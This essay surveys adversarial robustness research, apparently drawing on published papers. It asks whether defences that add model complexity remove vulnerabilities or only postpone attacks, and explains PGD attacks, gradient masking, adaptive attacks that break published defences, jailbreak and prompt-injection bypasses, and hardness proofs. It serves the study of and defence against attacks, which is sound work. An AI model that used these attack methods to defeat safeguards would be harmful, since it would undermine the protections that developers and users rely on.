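# Do Adversarial Robustness Defences That Add Model Complexity Remove Vulnerability or Only Postpone Attack?

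## Adversarial attacks, defences and what it means to remove a vulnerability

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research began with spam filters in the early 2000s and grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that tiny, calculated changes to a photograph could make an accurate image classifier name the wrong object. Language models have the same kind of weakness. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. A prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that diverts a model from its user's task.

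Many defences against these attacks make the system larger or more complicated. Engineers train a bigger network, combine several networks, put a filter in front of the model, or let the model compute for longer before it answers. Each addition makes the system more expensive, slower or less accurate. The addition may eliminate the inputs that cause errors, or it may only make them harder to find.

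### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, without changing the correct answer. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. Let x be an input that a classifier assigns to its correct class c, and let d be a measure of distance between inputs. The attacker may submit any input z for which d(x, z) ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. If the classifier assigns z to a class other than c, z is an adversarial example.

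Most image experiments measure distance as the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range.

The budget is part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask defenders to specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some attackers want any error, while others want a particular wrong answer. A malware author, for example, gains only if the detector labels a malicious program harmless, and need not keep changes small as long as the program still works.

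The attacker's knowledge matters most for judging defences. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and the defence, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results, which may include a score for every possible answer or just the final answer. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. The defender may still hold a secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

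Every claim of robustness is relative to a threat model. A classifier that withstands all changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value may still fail when someone rotates the image, but this failure does not refute the original claim.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. For language models, researchers more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the error or output the attacker wants. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack may lower it. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into one automatic test and ran it on 49 published networks without random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one network, and the gap exceeded ten percentage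 points for 13 of them.

### How invisible changes add up

Even a classifier that only computes a weighted sum can have adversarial examples. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the products, and chooses one class if the total is positive and another if it is negative. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01 and the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314, on a scale from 0 to 1.

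Changing one value moves the score by about 0.0003. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one, so that all 3,072 shifts point the same way:

(8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

An image with a score of −0.5 now scores +0.46 and changes class, although no single change is visible. This assumes that no value in the image is already at the limit of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, noise with random signs would typically move the score by only 0.017.

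Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that with budget ε, mean absolute weight m and n inputs, the score can shift by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs while each change stays the same size. When they attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They used a budget of 0.25, much larger than 8/255, but people can still read the digits easily.

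Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the same effect makes deep networks vulnerable, because they behave almost linearly around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts this with measurements showing many separate linear regions between an image and its adversarial version. The weighted sum shows how small changes can accumulate, but it does not establish why deep networks are vulnerable.

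In the linear case, the largest effect an attack can have on the score can also be calculated exactly. No allowed change can move the score by more than 0.96, so an image whose score is further than that from zero is safe from every attack in the threat model, including those not yet invented. In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early argument that complexity could help. A linear model cannot hold its output constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs. A deep network with enough units can represent a function that does both, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

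### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Deep networks have no such convenient formula, so an attacker has to search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack networks and to train them. It relies on a loss function L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attack runs as follows:

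1. Choose a random starting point x₀ within ε of the original image.
2. Run the network forward on the current point, then backward to obtain the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times and submit the result.

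Each round computes xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))). The attacker can restart from other random points and keep the best result. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single round with α = ε and no random start.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence by training the model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max objective:

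min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, S for the set of allowed changes, and E for the average over the data. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep that damage small. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

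If training could bring this objective close to zero, no allowed attack would work, because the maximum covers every allowed change. But PGD finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around sample images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that gradient-based methods seldom miss a much worse input nearby, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not rule one out.

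They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps of size 2. Their network's robust accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against twenty steps. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% under ordinary training. Croce and Hein later attacked a network from this work and lowered its robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. This three-point drop under a much more varied attack suggests that most of the gain was real.

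### What defences add and what they cost

Added complexity means the extra parameters, components, randomness or computation that a defence brings to a system. It takes six main forms.

| Addition | How it is supposed to help | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | Gives the model room for a more intricate boundary between classes | Training and inference compute |
| Ensemble | Forces the attacker to defeat several models at once | Training and inference compute for every member |
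| Purifier | Passes the input through a generative model meant to wash out adversarial changes before classification | Inference compute, clean accuracy |
| Detector | Flags suspicious inputs or outputs and blocks them | Inference compute, wrongly refused inputs |
| Randomness | Varies the computation so that the attacker cannot predict it | Clean accuracy, repeated runs |
| Longer reasoning | Gives a language model more computation in which to check a request | Inference compute |

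Detectors for language models are often safeguard classifiers, separate models or probes that screen inputs and outputs for harmful content.

Developers use training compute once per model, whereas the model uses inference compute for every answer it generates. Researchers measure both in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Some defences clearly increase inference compute. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If the second run makes the same tool calls as the first, the system concludes that the calls came from injected text.

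Defences can also make a system worse for honest users. Carlini and colleagues point out that where attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be too much. A detector's threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and wrongly refused inputs, so a catch rate is not very informative without the matching false-alarm rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that detectors could not catch the subtler prompt injections without flagging many more harmless inputs.

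### Removed, reduced or postponed

A defence removes a vulnerability within a threat model if no attack the threat model allows can succeed. It reduces the vulnerability if fewer inputs have adversarial examples. It postpones attack if the adversarial examples remain but are harder to find. Mądry and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they described the defender's aim as a model with no adversarial examples, or at least one for which an adversary "cannot find them easily".

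Suppose the linear classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 400 of those have scores too far from zero for the attacker to change their classification. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its true robust accuracy is 40%. Retraining that raises the 400 to 600 reduces the vulnerability, and retraining that protects all 950 removes it for that test set.

Now suppose the engineer leaves the weights alone and makes the system output only a class label, with no score. Tiny changes to an image almost never change its label, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Measured robust accuracy jumps to nearly 95%, but the same 550 images can still be attacked by anyone who works out the signs of the weights another way, such as through repeated queries. This is gradient masking, in which the defence hides or scrambles the gradients that attacks follow but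 does not remove the adversarial examples.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, quantified this. The true adversarial risk is the average loss under the worst allowed change to each input. A measured risk is the average loss under the changes that one particular attack finds, so it can never exceed the true risk. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. A defence that reduces vulnerability lowers the true risk, whereas one that only postpones attack lowers only the measured risk, which raises the obscurity. Real defences can do some of both, in which case it is useful to measure how much of the reduction in measured risk remains under a stronger attack.

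### Why a failed attack proves none of these

A successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, because it produces an adversarial example that anyone can check. A failed attack is equally consistent with all three cases, and also with a defence that only disrupts that one attack. Croce and Hein tested a network that kept a robust accuracy of 89.48% against one of their four attacks and 0.00% against another with the same budget. In a different network, PGD barely worked because the output scores were so large that the computed gradients rounded to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant made the attack effective again without changing any of the network's decisions.

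Random testing is weaker still. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

Researchers therefore treat the adaptive attack, one designed for the specific defence being tested, as the minimum standard of evidence. If a component blocks the gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence is not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, when they weakened all thirteen defences they examined, although nearly all had survived adaptive tests by their own designers.

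Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such work, which would make expert labour a large part of the effort an attack takes. That conclusion is now less secure. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language-model agents can break published defences, the strongest agent broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 in real research code. These results date from early 2025, so they are better evidence that untidy code is an obstacle than of what newer agents can do.

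Only a proof can establish that a defence has removed a vulnerability. A certificate proves that no change to a given input within a stated budget alters the prediction, but Carlini and colleagues stress that it gives no assurance about inputs that have not been checked. Without a certificate, the evidence for a defence is that many different adaptive attacks have failed. Simple checks can strengthen that evidence. For example, a larger budget should raise the attack success rate, and attacks that ignore gradients should not outperform attacks that use them. If they do, the defence is probably masking gradients.

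### Cryptographic hardness and a day on a GPU cluster

A defence that only postpones attack can still be useful. Modern encryption is one, since anyone can in principle try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Each further bit doubles the attacker's work while adding almost none for the defender.

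Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed twelve language-model defences, apply this standard. They accept a defence that relies on computational difficulty if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. They do not accept one that can be broken with a fixed amount of computation on ordinary hardware, such as a cluster of GPUs (the processors that run most AI models) working for 24 hours. An attacker with enough at stake will obtain that hardware and break the defence.

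The standard is strict, and it suits some threats better than others. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers, who will not rent a cluster for a day. The strictness is easier to justify against a universal jailbreak, because the attacker has to run the search only once and can then reuse or share the result until the developer notices and blocks it.

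## Proofs about model size, accuracy and the relative difficulty of attack and defence

Theorists have tried to work out in advance which vulnerabilities extra size or computation could remove. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why all known classification algorithms are vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier for the task, finding one may take too much training data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. The list omits model size, which became the subject of a later theorem. Each proof holds only under its own assumptions about the data, so much of the disagreement is over whether real images satisfy them.

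### Lipschitz constants and the law of robustness

A function's Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which its output can change as its input moves. If the constant is L, then

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. A small constant limits what an attacker can do. If a two-class classifier gives an image a score of 0.5 and changes its answer at zero, a constant of 2 means that no change shorter than 0.25 can alter the predicted class. Some defences with mathematical guarantees, including randomised smoothing, work by keeping this rate low.

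The constant depends on how one measures distance. For the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, it is 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72 if distance means the largest change to any pixel value, and √3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.55 if it means straight-line (Euclidean) distance.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs a great many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input, and p the number of parameters. Suppose the labels contain some random noise, and the model fits them so closely that it must be fitting part of the noise too. Then, with high probability, its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is at least about

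√(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with one parameter per training image, the formula gives a lower bound of about 55 on the Lipschitz constant. The bound falls to about 2 with 36.5 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million. Because p is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many parameters, so a bound of 0.5 would take about 614 million. These values are useful only for comparing sizes, because the formula leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for how much of the noise the model fits.

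The proof works by counting functions. It starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L and training labels that are coin flips between +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so at least one of the outputs +1 and −1 must be rare, with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²) per input. The chance that the function matches all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the law that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

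Bubeck and Sellke make three main assumptions:

- **Isoperimetry.** Every smooth function of the inputs stays close to its average value on nearly all of them. This is true of high-dimensional Gaussian data and of points spread evenly over a sphere, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- **Label noise.** Without it, even a small class of models might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly, and there would be no lower bound to prove.
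- **Well-behaved parameters.** Small changes to the weights change the output only slightly, and the weights are not astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail for three-layer networks if the weights have no size limit.

Nobody knows how well photographs satisfy the first assumption. Images of real objects fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so their "effective dimension" may be far below the pixel count. Bubeck and Sellke hope the law still holds with this effective dimension in place of d. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they guess it is around a hundredth of the pixel count. Robust models would then need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robustly trained networks of the time.

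They rightly call this comparison highly speculative. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would put nd at about 5.6 × 10⁸, within the range of networks that already existed. They prefer the larger number because data packed into a smaller region behave as if they had more dimensions. But the forecast can change by a factor of fifty or more depending on the effective dimension, which nobody has measured reliably.

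### Why a large model may still be fragile

The law is a lower bound. It shows that a small model cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but it does not show that training a large model will produce a smooth function, because a network with a billion parameters can represent very rough functions as well as smooth ones.

A function can fit its training data smoothly without learning to classify new images. To show that the bound is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with n(d + 1) parameters, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. It stores every training image with its label and places a smooth bump around each one. It fits every label exactly and has a small Lipschitz constant, but it outputs zero for any input that is not close to a stored image.

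A trainer can also avoid the law's conclusion by not fitting the noise, for example by stopping training early. Distilling a large network into a small one does not avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke prove that distillation improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the original network.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about smooth functions and proved a weaker bound of √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region. They kept the assumption of noisy labels, which they justify by citing an audit that found about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets to be inaccurate or mislabelled. For CIFAR-10 their bound falls to 1 at 50,000 parameters, so it barely constrains modern networks. They infer that a smooth fit may need only about as many parameters as there are examples, and they point to CIFAR-10 models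 that fit the training set robustly with a million parameters. The bound is consistent with this inference but doesn't prove it. They also state that size is necessary but not sufficient.

Their second bound, n^(1/d), holds for any number of parameters, so in principle no model can fit a large enough noisy dataset smoothly. In practice, if d is the number of pixel values, the bound is too weak to matter for datasets of realistic size. For CIFAR-10 it is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, and increasing it to 2 would take around 10⁹²⁵ images.

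All these bounds concern how a model fits its training data, whereas users care about robust accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two a "fantastic open problem", and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, worked on part of it. They study the gap between a model's average worst-case squared error on new data and the same error on its training set. If the label noise has variance σ², no model can have an average error below σ² on new data. On the training set, however, a smooth model that has fitted the noise keeps a low error even under attack. With ordinary training error R and an attack radius ρ, its worst-case training error is at most (√R + Lρ)². The gap is therefore at least

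σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

If σ² is 0.25, R is 0.16 and Lρ is 0.05, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475. Smoothness here makes the model look more robust on its training data than it is on new data. More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over all smooth functions, the bound grows as n^(1/d), as in the earlier work, but among functions with small error it also depends on the attack radius. Neither version shows that adding parameters raises robust accuracy on new inputs, so the evidence that it does comes from training experiments.

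### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

For some tasks, there may be no model of any size that is both highly accurate and robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed one such task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. A coin flip decides the label y, which is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, which are random numbers with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

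With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature alone has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A model trained only for accuracy will rely on this average. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount in the wrong direction, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 and cuts its accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker cannot flip the strong feature, because that would require a change of 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without this attack.

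Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on only 1% of inputs, but the strong feature is wrong for 5%. The classifier is therefore right on at least four-fifths of that 5%, and for those inputs it must rely on the weak features over the strong one. An attacker can take an ordinary input, whose strong feature is right, and reverse its weak features. The result is statistically identical to an input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, and the classifier assigns at least four-fifths of such inputs to that other class. At most a fifth of ordinary inputs are still classified correctly after the attack, so robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

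On this task, any classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and the two can be equal only if clean accuracy falls to 95%. More data or a larger network cannot raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself. A defender can remove the vulnerability, but only by giving up almost five percentage points of clean accuracy.

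Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image collections differ from the constructed task, in which the two classes overlap and the attacker's budget is as large as the distance between the class averages in each weak feature. They measured how far apart real classes are, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

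| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

After leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN, images from different classes are more than twice the budget ε apart in every dataset. Changing one image by ε can therefore never produce something that is also within ε of an image from another class.

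From this they proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever all classes are at least 2r apart. For an input x, the classifier computes the distance from x to the nearest member of each class, divides it by r, and chooses the class with the smallest result. An unaltered image of a cat scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. An attacker who moves the image by at most r can change each score by at most 1, so "cat" scores at most 1 and every other class at least 1. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 0.106, more than three times the change attackers are usually allowed.

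The classifier in this proof needs the distance to every possible cat image. With only a sample of them, it becomes a nearest-neighbour method, which has no such guarantee. The measurements also come from finite datasets, and a larger collection could contain closer pairs. Yang and colleagues accept that their result does not establish perfect accuracy on all possible images, but they argue that close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is enough to reject the claim that these benchmarks force a trade-off, but it does not show that any practical training method can avoid one. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that even where a perfect classifier exists, trained models may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when training stops them from using those features.

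Yang and colleagues also looked at why trained networks fall short. On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network had 93.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy against ten steps of PGD. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 83.5%, raised robust accuracy to 43.5%, and reduced the measured Lipschitz constant near the test images from 426 to 26. Robust accuracy on the training images was about 93%, so much of this robustness did not carry over to new images. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off units during training, raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% for one variant of adversarial training, with almost no change in clean accuracy, but slightly lowered robust accuracy for the basic version. These numbers come from a fairly weak attack, but the 50-point gap between training and test images suggests that a shortage of data is part of the problem.

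### The extra data that robustness requires

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that enough data for accuracy can be too little for robustness, even in a very simple task. The two classes are Gaussian clouds whose means are negatives of each other. The noise is set so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Learning a robust classifier takes about ε²√d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions and ε is the most an attacker can change each one.

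A numerical example shows why robustness requires more training examples. Suppose each input has d = 3,072 entries, every entry of the class average is +1 or −1, and each entry has added noise with a standard deviation of 3.7. A learner multiplies one example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the score averages about 3,072 in the right direction and typically varies by around 800, so the classifier is almost always correct. But the weights are mostly noise, with a mean absolute size of about 3.1. An attacker who can change each entry by up to 0.5 can move the score by 0.5 × 3.1 × 3,072 ≈ 4,800, which reverses nearly every answer. If the learner averages 14 examples, much of the noise cancels and the mean absolute size of the weights falls to about 1.2. The same attack then moves the score by only about 1,800, which leaves nearly every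 answer unchanged.

Averaging is close to the best possible method. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learning algorithm can produce a model of any kind that does better under attack than a fixed guess. A bigger network therefore cannot make up for missing examples in this setting.

A small change to the data can reverse the conclusion. In the second task, every input value is either +1 or −1, similar to MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a model that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. An attacker who can change each value by less than 1 cannot change its sign, so rounding restores the original input and removes the vulnerability. On MNIST, adding such a step to a standard network gave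 nearly the best robustness then known against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The same rounding would destroy most of the information in a colour photograph.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn were more optimistic about how much data robust learning needs in general. They showed that if a robust classifier exists and the learner can list a set of candidates that contains it, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 2ᵈ candidates, that number is roughly proportional to d. The learner tests every candidate against the data and keeps the one with the lowest worst-case error.

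*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a counterexample for larger sets of candidates. In its family of tasks, the sign of one coordinate always reveals the label, so a linear classifier can learn to be perfectly accurate. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, but a learner cannot find it from the data. The two results are compatible because the second family involves every possible two-valued function of d − 1 binary coordinates, and the logarithm of the number of such functions grows exponentially with d. Which result is closer to real images depends on how much structure those images have, which neither proof establishes.

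### "Exists" against "exists, for all"

Testing 2ᵈ candidates is out of the question for any realistic d, so even where data are plentiful the computation may be impossible. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the computational difficulty of attack and defence for ReLU networks, which combine sums and multiplications with the function max(x, 0). The attacker's problem is

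there exists x′ within ε of x such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The defender, who chooses the parameters θ during training, has to solve

there exists θ such that, for all x′ within ε of x, f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x)

The attacker needs only one input that works, while the defender needs a setting of the parameters that works against every input in the budget. In a toy case, suppose the attacker controls 20 binary choices and the defender another 20. A brute-force attack tries at most 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs. A brute-force defence may have to try a million settings and check a million inputs for each, about a trillion runs in all. A defence is also harder to check. Anyone can confirm a proposed attack by running the network on two inputs, but confirming a defence means searching for an attack and failing to find one.

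Marro and Lombardi proved that the attacker's problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The defender's problem, even for a single input, is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. A computer could check solutions to problems in this class quickly if it could also solve any NP problem in one step. Most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP.

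The proofs rely on the fact that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. Marro and Lombardi turn a formula into a network where finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true, a standard NP-complete problem. For the defender's problem, some variables become parameters and the others become inputs.

These proofs concern the worst case. They use specially constructed networks, and Marro and Lombardi did not consider how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Their definition of robustness also ignores accuracy, so a network that gives the same answer to every input would count as robust. The defence problem is hard only where the permitted parameter settings exclude such a network. A problem that is hard in the worst case can also be easy for typical networks. Attack is NP-complete, yet twenty steps of PGD are enough to fool an ordinary image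 classifier. Defence could likewise be hard in the worst case but manageable on real data.

Marro and Lombardi offer the asymmetry as a reason why attackers keep breaking new defences. They point out that logical problems of the "exists, for all" form are much harder to solve in practice than plain "exists" problems, and conjecture that the same is true of neural networks. The analogy is reasonable, but it is not evidence about any particular defence. The paper also acknowledges that attackers have simpler advantages. They can work on one input at a time, while the defender must protect most of the input space without losing much accuracy.

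### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

Other proofs concern learning from random examples and do not rely on specially built networks. The main theorem of Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn describes a task on which an accurate linear separator can be learned quickly. A robust classifier also exists, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm in a very broad class can find it, even when the perturbations are small.

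These algorithms learn through statistical queries, which return averages over the data, such as the average gradient of the loss, with a small error. They never examine individual examples. Logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, both work this way. In the constructed task, the two classes are far apart along a few hidden directions, but along those directions both classes match many of the summary statistics of Gaussian noise. Averages therefore give almost no information about where the hidden directions are, so an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find them.

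Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) later replaced the restriction on algorithms with a cryptographic assumption in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. They constructed a task with a classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs, and proved that learning the task is hard if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. Degwekar and colleagues (2019) extended this work in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*. According to Marro and Lombardi's summary of the 2019 result, reaching 99% robust accuracy on certain tasks is as hard as Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of recovering a secret string of bits from the parities of various subsets of those bits when some of the parities are wrong.

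These results are stronger than the worst-case ones in one respect, because the difficulty lies in typical random samples and not in a few contrived networks. However, the tasks are themselves contrived, since their designers used cryptographic tools to hide the robust pattern, and there is no evidence that the pattern is so well hidden in photographs of cats and dogs. People recognise such images despite small perturbations, which suggests that some process can learn the robust pattern, though not necessarily gradient descent on a labelled dataset. The proofs establish that the existence of a robust classifier, on which Yang and colleagues rely, does not guarantee that anyone can train one.

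### Counter-Attack and hardness that helps the defender

Marro and Lombardi's asymmetry applies to defences that fix the parameters during training. A defence that examines each input as it arrives has an easier job, because it needs to check only that one input. They demonstrate this with a scheme called Counter-Attack:

1. The system receives an input and the classifier assigns it a class.
2. The system attacks the input itself, searching for any point within ε that the classifier would put in a different class.
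3. If the search finds one, the system flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to a slower and more reliable judge, such as a person.
4. Otherwise it returns the classifier's answer.

The scheme detects every adversarial example within the budget ε because distance is symmetric. Suppose an attacker alters a clean image x by at most ε to produce x′, which the classifier puts in a different class. Then x is also within ε of x′, so an exact search around x′ will always find an image in a different class and flag x′.

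An attacker with a larger budget ε′ may still succeed, but must find an x′ for which the classifier gives the same wrong class to every point within distance ε. Marro and Lombardi proved that this "exists, for all" problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while running the defence is only NP-hard. The harder problem has therefore moved from the defender to the attacker. This result also concerns the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi expect the scheme to be easy to fool when ε′ is much larger than ε.

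Counter-Attack thus prevents successful attacks within its threat model, but it does so by rejecting inputs, and the underlying classifier remains as vulnerable as before. It can also reject a large share of honest users' inputs. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the twenty-step attack turned correct answers into errors for 41.5% of test images. An exact Counter-Attack at 8/255 would flag all of these images even without any modification. The scheme is therefore practical only with a classifier that is already robust on most inputs.

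Exact search is also slow. Marro and Lombardi tested it on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine small networks per dataset. The experiment took around 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour per image for each network, although the largest network had only about 80,000 parameters. On average, the solver still failed to find the exact distance within tolerance for 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases.

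A pool of seven faster approximate attacks, run for about eight hours on one desktop computer, overestimated the distance to the nearest differently classified point by an average of only 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10. The errors were regular enough that a defender could largely correct for them. But when an approximate search finds no differently classified point nearby, one may still exist, and these networks were not designed to make the search fail. Marro and Lombardi did not test whether an attacker who knows which search the defender runs could find inputs on which it fails.

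Cryptography can give the defender a much larger computational advantage if legitimate inputs carry something an attacker cannot forge. According to Marro and Lombardi, Garg and colleagues (2020) showed that requiring a valid cryptographic signature with each input can stop attackers who have limited computing power. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changing the signed data makes it invalid. Adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker would have to forge a signature to submit one, and modern encryption relies on the same kind of computational barrier. Signatures suit files that travel from a trusted sender to a classifier. They don't protect against someone who puts stickers on a road sign, because the camera would also sign the altered scene.

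## Experiments on why models are vulnerable

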